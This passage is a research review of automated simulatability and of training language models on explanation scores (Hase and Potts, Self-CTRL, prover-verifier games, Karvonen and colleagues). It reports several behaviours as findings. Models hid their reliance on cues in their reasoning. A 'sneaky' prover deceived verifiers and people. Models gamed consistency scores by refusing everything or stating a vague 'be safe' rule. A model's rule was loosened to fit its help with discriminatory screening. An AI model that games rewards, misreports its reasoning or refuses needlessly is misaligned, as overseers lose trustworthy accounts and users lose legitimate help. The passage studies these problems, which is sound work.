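A simulator can replace a person only if explanations affect both in similar ways. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Task | Person with person | GPT-4 with person | GPT-3 with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

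GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is less impressive for the second task, where agreement between people was only fair. The workers also had to pass a test and follow strict rules about what an explanation implied, so ordinary readers might have agreed less.

Hong and Roth tested 28 volunteers and two language models as simulators. With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose by two percentage points, GPT-3.5's by about 30 and GPT-4.1's by about 15. The language models' gains are averages over explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's explanations.

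Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The volunteers had to guess every time, but the simulators could decline to guess, and the researchers counted declining as a wrong answer. The table shows GPT-3.5's results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, with follow-up questions written by GPT-4.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which GPT-3.5 made a guess | 56.6% | 91.4% |
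| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy when declining counts as wrong | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The last row shows a gain of 33 points, but accuracy on the questions GPT-3.5 answered rose by only four. If it had answered the questions it declined by coin toss, its accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%, a gain of about 16 points. The explanations mainly made GPT-3.5 guess more often, just as they raised the volunteers' confidence much more than their accuracy.

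How declined questions are treated can also change which explanations look better. On the same follow-up questions, explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy slightly less than the step-by-step ones did (31.8 points against 33.1), but they produced a larger gain on the questions where GPT-3.5 guessed rather than declined (6.6 points against 4.0).

GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as the volunteers on about 60% of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on about 57%. Chance agreement would be 50%. After seeing explanations, GPT-3.5 and the volunteers agreed on 82% of questions when the follow-up added a relevant fact, but on only 30% when it overturned an assumption in the original question. Evaluators therefore have little reason to assume that an explanation that helps a simulator will help a person by a similar amount.

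### Attributions against written reasons

Because a simulator reads text, evaluators can use one to compare very different kinds of explanation once they have put them into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared feature attributions with reasons that models wrote themselves. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages did not answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

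The attribution method measured how changes to parts of the passage affected the answer. A fixed template then presented the most influential sentence, the most influential word or both. In another version, a language model rewrote the attribution in more fluent prose. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of GPT-5-mini's predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

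| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Fluent writing did not help, and adding the most influential word to the sentence made the explanation less useful. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, step-by-step reasoning again helped most in predicting Llama's answers, and the single sentence was again the best form of attribution.

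Much of the benefit from step-by-step reasoning carried over to predicting other models. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models' answers. Reasoning that works through a passage can help with any question about it. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included a remark that the passage didn't mention this office. The simulator then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaks, even though the test used a different question.

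Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to imitate the original ones, with and without explanations in the training data. Step-by-step reasoning helped here too. For attributions presented with templates, the student results agreed little or not at all with the simulator results, and in some cases the ranking tended to reverse. An explanation that helps a simulator make an immediate prediction may not help a student learn how the model behaves in general. The study had no human participants, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely its results would match people's.

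Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations written for users were more helpful than the models' step-by-step reasoning. The explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722. Each new case closely resembled the explained one, so a short list of the important features was often enough. The choice of test inputs may therefore affect which kind of explanation looks better.

### The free parameters of automated simulatability

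The table sorts the free parameters by their most serious effect.

| Free parameter | Most serious effect | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mostly changes the scores only | A clearer layout can help with nearly every explanation |
| Normalisation | Changes the ranking | Models with different baselines can swap places |
| Baseline | Changes the ranking | Withholding the original answer favours some models |
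| Simulator | Changes the ranking | The same explanations can help one simulator and hinder another |
| Treatment of declined questions | Changes the ranking | Some explanations mainly encourage guessing |
| Test inputs | Trivial optimum | If the simulator has to predict the explained answer itself, stating it is enough |
| Hidden or visible labels | Trivial optimum | If the labels are hidden, naming the class is enough |

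When Poché and colleagues reorganised ConSim's prompt and asked for one prediction at a time, scores rose for eight of ten prompt types. Scores under the old and new layouts correlated at 0.87, so the order stayed broadly the same. The prompt given to the model under test seems to matter less. Mayne and colleagues described one model's role in three ways (for example, as a medical assistant, a physician or a cardiologist), and its normalized score stayed between 0.26 and 0.30.

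Normalization cannot change the ranking of explanation methods for one model if they share the same simulator and test inputs, because they then have the same baseline and the formula divides every gain by the same number. Different models have different baselines, so normalization can change their ranking. GPT-5 nano had a larger raw gain than GPT-5.2 (10.0 points against 9.6) but a lower normalized score (0.33 against 0.35). Both differences are within the margin of error, so neither ranking is reliable.

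Changing the baseline had a clearer effect. Mayne and colleagues usually show the simulator the model's original answer even when they withhold the explanation. When they withheld the answer too, the smallest Qwen 3 model went from the lowest score in its family to the highest. This model nearly always gave the same answer, so seeing one answer was very informative about the others. With the new baseline, that information was included in the measured gain.

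More capable simulators tend to benefit less from explanations. In the same study, the three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 percentage points and the two stronger ones about 5. The difference remained after normalising, with scores of about 0.33 to 0.36 for the weaker simulators and 0.23 for the stronger ones, although the stronger ones made fewer predictions.

The five simulators ranked the 18 models fairly similarly, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over four simulators at a time raised the agreement between the resulting rankings to 0.95, but an average can hide a difference between weak and strong simulators. That difference matters more when the score becomes a training reward, because training can produce explanations that help weak simulators but hurt strong ones.

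## Training language models on explanation scores

A simulator's score takes little enough compute that researchers can calculate it thousands of times, so they can also use it to train the model that writes the explanations. In the simplest version, an explanation gets a reward of 1 if it leads the simulator to correctly predict the model's answer to another question, and 0 otherwise.

As with path length in tree regularization, such a reward gives no direct training signal. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model write several explanations, scoring them with the simulator, and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers can also collect explanations that pass the test and train the model to imitate them. Either way, the choice of simulator and test inputs affects the model as well as its score.

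### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this idea to models' step-by-step reasoning. They worked mainly with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and Qwen3-235B. Their method has five steps:

1. Create pairs of inputs. In one kind of pair, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and the counterfactual input is the same question without the cue. In the other kind, a language model writes a new question closely related to the original.
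2. Run the model on both inputs. Record its reasoning and answer for the original and its answer for the counterfactual.
3. Give the simulator the original question, the reasoning, the answer and the counterfactual question, and ask it to predict the model's second answer. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right. Then repeat the prediction without the reasoning, as a baseline.
4. If no reasoning passes, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite it, for up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
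5. Train the model to produce reasoning that passes and to avoid reasoning that fails. Then return to step 2, for up to six rounds in all.

Suppose the model answers B when the question includes the professor's opinion and A when it doesn't. If its reasoning contains only substantive grounds for B, the simulator will predict B in both cases and be wrong about the second. If the reasoning supports A but gives the professor's opinion as the reason for answering B, the simulator can correctly predict A for the question without the opinion.

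With rewriting, nearly every question has a good example for the model to imitate. If the original reasoning passes for 80% of questions and rewriting fixes 90% of the rest, 98% of questions have one.

The loss for each question is

−R × log p(passing reasoning and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(failing reasoning and answer))

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text and R is a weight. (A small constant keeps the second logarithm finite.) The loss falls when passing reasoning becomes more likely and failing reasoning less likely. Changing the 0.4 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference in early tests.

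R depends on the baseline prediction. It is 5 if the reasoning changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and lower for other examples. Extra weight on these examples trains the model to follow the cue as well as mention it, because the simulator usually needs the reasoning only when a cue has changed the answer, and p covers both the answer and the reasoning. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large enough models, while a higher weight could increase it. They also trained the model on its own answers to the counterfactual questions to keep those answers stable.

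### Results with inserted cues

The training cues changed about 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. A simulator that always assumed the cue had no effect would therefore be right about 65% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts used a different measure:

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

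A simulator scores zero if it never flags an answer as influenced by a cue, and 70% if it flags half of the influenced answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

Training raised this score by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of these, SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of answers that were not influenced. The simulator that saw only the answer did about as well before training as after, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Telling Qwen3-235B how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

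One example question is what would happen to the Sun's pull on Mars if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt wrongly marks "four times as much" as the correct answer. Before training, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning contained only a statement that this option was correct. After training, it contained a calculation showing that the pull would double and a remark that the comment seemed wrong. The model still gave the marked answer, but a reader could now see why. Hase and Potts intended this, since their method rewards a model for disclosing that it relied on a cue, whether or not it should have.

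### What the test inputs teach

For the questions written by a language model, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. The reasoning became more useful on SNLI, where its advantage over seeing the answer alone grew from 1.5 points to 2.4, and on a set of questions about justice, where it grew from 1.5 to 3. On two other datasets, the simulator improved just as much without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. Training had made the model easier to predict, as in EERM, without improving its explanations. There was no gain on MMLU.

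The model's answers to these questions were also unusually hard to simulate, because Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. They did this so that the simulator would need the model's reasoning. This gives explanations more chance to help, but a user's questions would usually include many on which the model and simulator agree.

Models trained on cues did not do better on the general questions, and models trained on the general questions did not do better on cues. A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. The model ended up guessing which cue to discuss. Reasoning about how it would treat a comment marking the answer did not help predict its response to a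 professor's opinion.

The general questions may pose the same problem, because they can change the original in many ways. When the change is an inserted cue, a model can earn the reward with one sentence about the cue, but it can't cover every change a user might ask about. A rejected loan applicant might want to know about a smaller loan, a later application or a different job. Whoever selects the training questions decides which of these changes the model learns to address.

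Even small changes to the cues can affect how much training helps. Training Qwen3-235B raised its score from 34% to 72% for persuading cues, which favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading cues, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The two kinds of cue changed the model's answers about equally often (22% and 18% of the time). The model learned the dissuading examples in its training data perfectly, but this didn't carry over to new questions.

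### Longer reasoning

Hase and Potts compared rewriting with pure reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight versions of its reasoning for each question and the simulator's success determined the reward.

| Result for gpt-oss-120b on MMLU | Rewriting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Score on new cues | 81% | About 67% |
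| Average length of reasoning (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

Both methods used the same test of success, which does not include length. Longer reasoning probably passed more often, so reinforcement learning favoured it. Rewriting could add a sentence about the cue and leave the rest unchanged. Users would have to read 50 more words to get the benefit of reinforcement learning.

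Rewriting works best when the researchers know what the reasoning should mention. It almost always succeeded for cues, but for only 70% to 80% of the general questions. For the general questions, Hase and Potts combined rewriting with 16 samples per question.

### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

When an explanation and a model's behaviour disagree, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a method around this choice. The model receives two separate prompts. One asks how it handles a certain kind of request, and the other is a request of that kind. The model can't see either response while writing the other. A consistency score then measures how well the two match, and training minimises

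λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Both losses fall as consistency rises. Here λ determines whether training changes the explanations, the behaviour or both, not how much weight explainability gets relative to accuracy. With λ = 0, only the explanations change, and with λ = 1, only the behaviour does. With λ = 0.5, the two move towards each other, a little like the blended target in linear EERM.

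The researchers first tested the method on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model learned to imitate flips of every coin, but the researchers told it the underlying chances for only 50 of them. The explanation is the chance of heads that the model states, p, and its score is

(share of heads × log p) + (share of tails × log(1 − p))

Suppose the model's own coin flips come up heads 70% of the time. Stating 70% scores −0.61, stating 50% scores −0.69, and stating 90% scores −0.76, so the accurate description scores highest.

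Pres and colleagues trained only the model's explanations, using 40 of the other 50 coins, and tested the model on the remaining ten. They scored how closely its stated chances matched its own flips, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. Training raised the score from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true chances for the 40 coins reached 0.62.

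Allowing the flips to change would create a trivial optimum. A coin that always lands heads, and is described that way, scores zero, the highest possible value. To avoid this, Pres and colleagues added a penalty for drift in the flips.

### Rules about refusing requests

The second test used Llama-3.1-8B and rules about which requests it would refuse. Eight copies of the language model each judged whether a response complied with the stated rule, and the consistency score was the average of their verdicts.

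Pres and colleagues then measured normalized simulatability gain, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. They also counted how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded and how often Llama refused harmless ones.

| Training | Simulatability gain | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
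|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 15% | 3% or less |
| λ = 0 (explanations change) | 0.81 | Below 15% | 3% |
| λ = 0.5 (both change) | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
| λ = 1 (behaviour changes) | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

The odd result in the last row comes from a higher baseline. Training the model to follow its own rules should make those rules better predictors, but here it mainly made the model easier to predict without them. Without seeing a rule, Gemini predicted 73% of the original model's responses and 78.5% of the responses of the model trained with λ = 1. The scores in the table imply that its accuracy with the rules barely changed, from about 71% to 72%. The original rules were vague, so training the model to satisfy them made it more cautious in a general way that Gemini could predict without reading them.

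Behaviour training looks more effective in another test. Gemini read each rule and wrote requests that the model should refuse under that rule. The original model refused 36% of these requests. The trained models refused 62% with λ = 1, 91% with λ = 0.5 and 92% with λ = 0.

A drawback of λ = 0 is that the score can rise because the rule prohibits less, even when the model's behavior doesn't change. In one example, a user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag people from minority backgrounds who might not fit a university's traditional values. The original rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model offered to help, so the consistency score was zero. After explanation training, the rule prohibited only things like instructions for suicide and recipes for illegal explosives, so the score was perfect even though the model still offered to help.

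An auditor might prefer the new rule because it describes the model's behaviour more accurately, but the applicants are no better off. The score doesn't show whether the model started following the old rule or stopped claiming to follow it.

### The collapse to "be safe"

The simplest way for a model to be consistent is to say that it refuses every request and then refuse every request. It can also state a rule so vague that almost any response complies with it. In early versions of Self-CTRL, models often gave the principle "be safe" for every kind of request. Such a rule could earn a high score without helping anyone predict what the model would do.

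Pres and colleagues made several changes to prevent these trivial optima:

- They grouped the requests into ten broad categories that don't overlap. For each one, they asked the model what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions.
- They gave the eight jurors conflicting ethical outlooks, such as judging by consequences or judging by duties. A vague rule should divide such a jury more than a precise one does.
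- When training behaviour, they added 0.4 times an engagement score, which is low when the model refuses a request without a reason in its rule.
- They continued ordinary training on following instructions whenever behaviour could change, so that the model wouldn't start refusing everything.

The jurors judge whether a response complies with a rule, which is easier than predicting the response from the rule. For a question about the history of gunpowder, both an answer and a refusal could comply with a rule against giving instructions for making explosives. A score based on prediction would favour a rule that made clear which to expect. Pres and colleagues tried such a score, but their small jurors gave similar probabilities to different responses. Pres and colleagues consider the compliance test their method's biggest limitation.

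The changes also didn't help enough with Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused any of the training requests. Suppose one rule is "I refuse dangerous requests" and another lists exactly what the model refuses. If the model answers every request in the test, both rules can get full marks. Qwen's jurors nearly all agreed from the start, and its consistency scores were high, but its explanations became only slightly more useful for prediction. None of the training requests were near the boundary between answering and refusing, so they couldn't be used to locate it. Pres and colleagues recommend including requests on both sides of the boundary, but left this for future work.

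### The scale of a reward

The factor of 0.4 on the engagement score means little without knowing the scale of the jury's score. Self-CTRL uses a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO standardises their rewards:

signal = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive signals more likely and those with negative signals less likely. As *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the signals. For example, two explanations scored 0.6 and 0.8 get signals of −0.71 and 0.71, as they would if they were scored 60 and 80.

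This removes some of the free parameters of automated simulatability. If all the explanations in a group have the same baseline, accuracy, gain in accuracy and normalized gain produce the same training signal.

With two rewards, scale matters again. Suppose the total reward is 1 for a correct answer plus w times the explanation score.

| Response | Reward for the answer | Explanation score | Total with w = 1 | Total with w = 2 |
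|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Training favours the correct answer when w is 1 and the better explanation when w is 2. Scoring explanations from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 would have the same effect as doubling w. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling rewards can change which responses GRPO favours.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately before adding them. The scale of each reward then no longer matters, but its weight still does. In the example, A gets 0.71 for its answer and −0.71 for its explanation, while B gets the reverse. With equal weights, training favours neither, but a slightly higher weight on one reward makes it favour whichever scores better on that reward. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes separate standardisation as an implicit form of weighting.

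Separate standardisation can also magnify trivial differences. If the two explanations scored 0.50 and 0.51, their signals would still be −0.71 and 0.71. The 0.01 difference might be noise in the simulator's predictions, but it would count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

Standardising each reward separately preserves information that adding the rewards first can destroy. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, one of which earns neither. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first, so the other response gets a signal of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. With separate standardisation, it gets 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

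Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model may optimize for it almost regardless of how the rewards are weighted. They had more success giving the easier reward only when the harder one exceeded a threshold. A developer could, for example, reward a clear explanation only if the answer is correct. Someone must then choose the threshold, much as setting a limit on uncertainty means choosing η instead of λ.

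### Training for a smaller reader

In an earlier OpenAI project, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined rewards for correctness and clarity in a different way. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a prover model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a smaller verifier model could check. They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader can tell whether they are right. A legible solution need not show how the model found the answer.

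Training takes place in rounds:

1. Train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it gives the correct ones higher scores.
2. Train the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that do.
3. Add the new solutions to the mixture and train the verifier again.

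The sneaky prover supplies subtle mistakes for the verifier to learn from. Without them, a helpful prover might earn its reward by finding a style that the verifier accepts too easily.

When a solution's verifier score is above its group's average, the helpful prover's reward is the difference if the solution is correct and the negative of that difference if it is incorrect. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, even if it is correct. The reward therefore discourages methods that work but are hard to follow.

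Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding persuasiveness only when the solution matched the prover's role, for example when a helpful prover's solution was correct. This resembles the conditional reward of Liu and colleagues, but here it made training less effective. This may be because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

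Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When training used the verifier, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the solutions about as well as those written before training, and far more of the solutions were correct. The prover was still less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

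The contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. This suggests that mistakes designed to fool a small model also fool people, but the result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

Verifier size is another free parameter. Results were similar when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to read. Solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped the very small and very large verifiers.

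### Explanations that mislead stronger simulators

A weak reader may be a poor guide when the text doesn't contain the evidence needed to check it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models to explain odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. To find the causes, an AI agent edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

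The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to imitate explanations based on such experiments. They did not use a simulator's success as a reward. After training, they gave simulators new conversations, with or without the model's explanation, and asked them to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

They used five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B, a small model, to Anthropic's much more capable Opus 4.8. Before training, the explanations helped none of the simulators. After training, the explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose by relying on the explanations.

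This training would have looked like an improvement if measured with a weak simulator, but harmful if measured with a strong one. If the weak simulator had also supplied the reward, training could have reinforced the misleading explanations. The maths solutions in the earlier project were easier to check because a careful reader could find a mistake in the working, whereas a reader can't tell from an explanation alone whether renaming a parameter would have changed the model's answer.

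In another test, Karvonen and colleagues showed models posts about personal disputes, with the user's opinion added as a cue, and asked them to explain their verdicts. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82% of cases where it hadn't. The larger model did better, at 61% and 31%. Counterfactual simulation training penalises false attributions like these, because they lead the simulator to predict a change that doesn't happen.

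Training the models to answer yes-or-no questions about specific edits worked more consistently than training them to write explanations. Their predictions improved on new conversations and on cues, which the training had not included. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that the models were using private knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for models' own explanations, in a test based mostly on tables of personal data.

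### Training the reasoning itself

A general objection to optimising a model's reasoning text is that this can make it less informative about how the model reaches its answers. Hase and Potts's results on inserted cues are some evidence against this, since the reasoning became much more useful for prediction while the answers alone did not. Hase and Potts accept that the benefit may not extend to entirely new kinds of question. Kirchner and colleagues suggest keeping the reasoning separate from the proof the model shows readers, so that the model can be clear without giving up methods that are hard to follow.

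Self-CTRL trains descriptions of behaviour instead of the reasoning behind each answer. Pres and colleagues warn that it may still discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words, and that it can miss rare behaviour that doesn't appear during training. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on follow-up questions about its behaviour, with a penalty for changing its responses to ordinary prompts, and found that those responses stayed almost the same. They suggest doing this kind of training last, when the behaviour to be explained is no longer changing.
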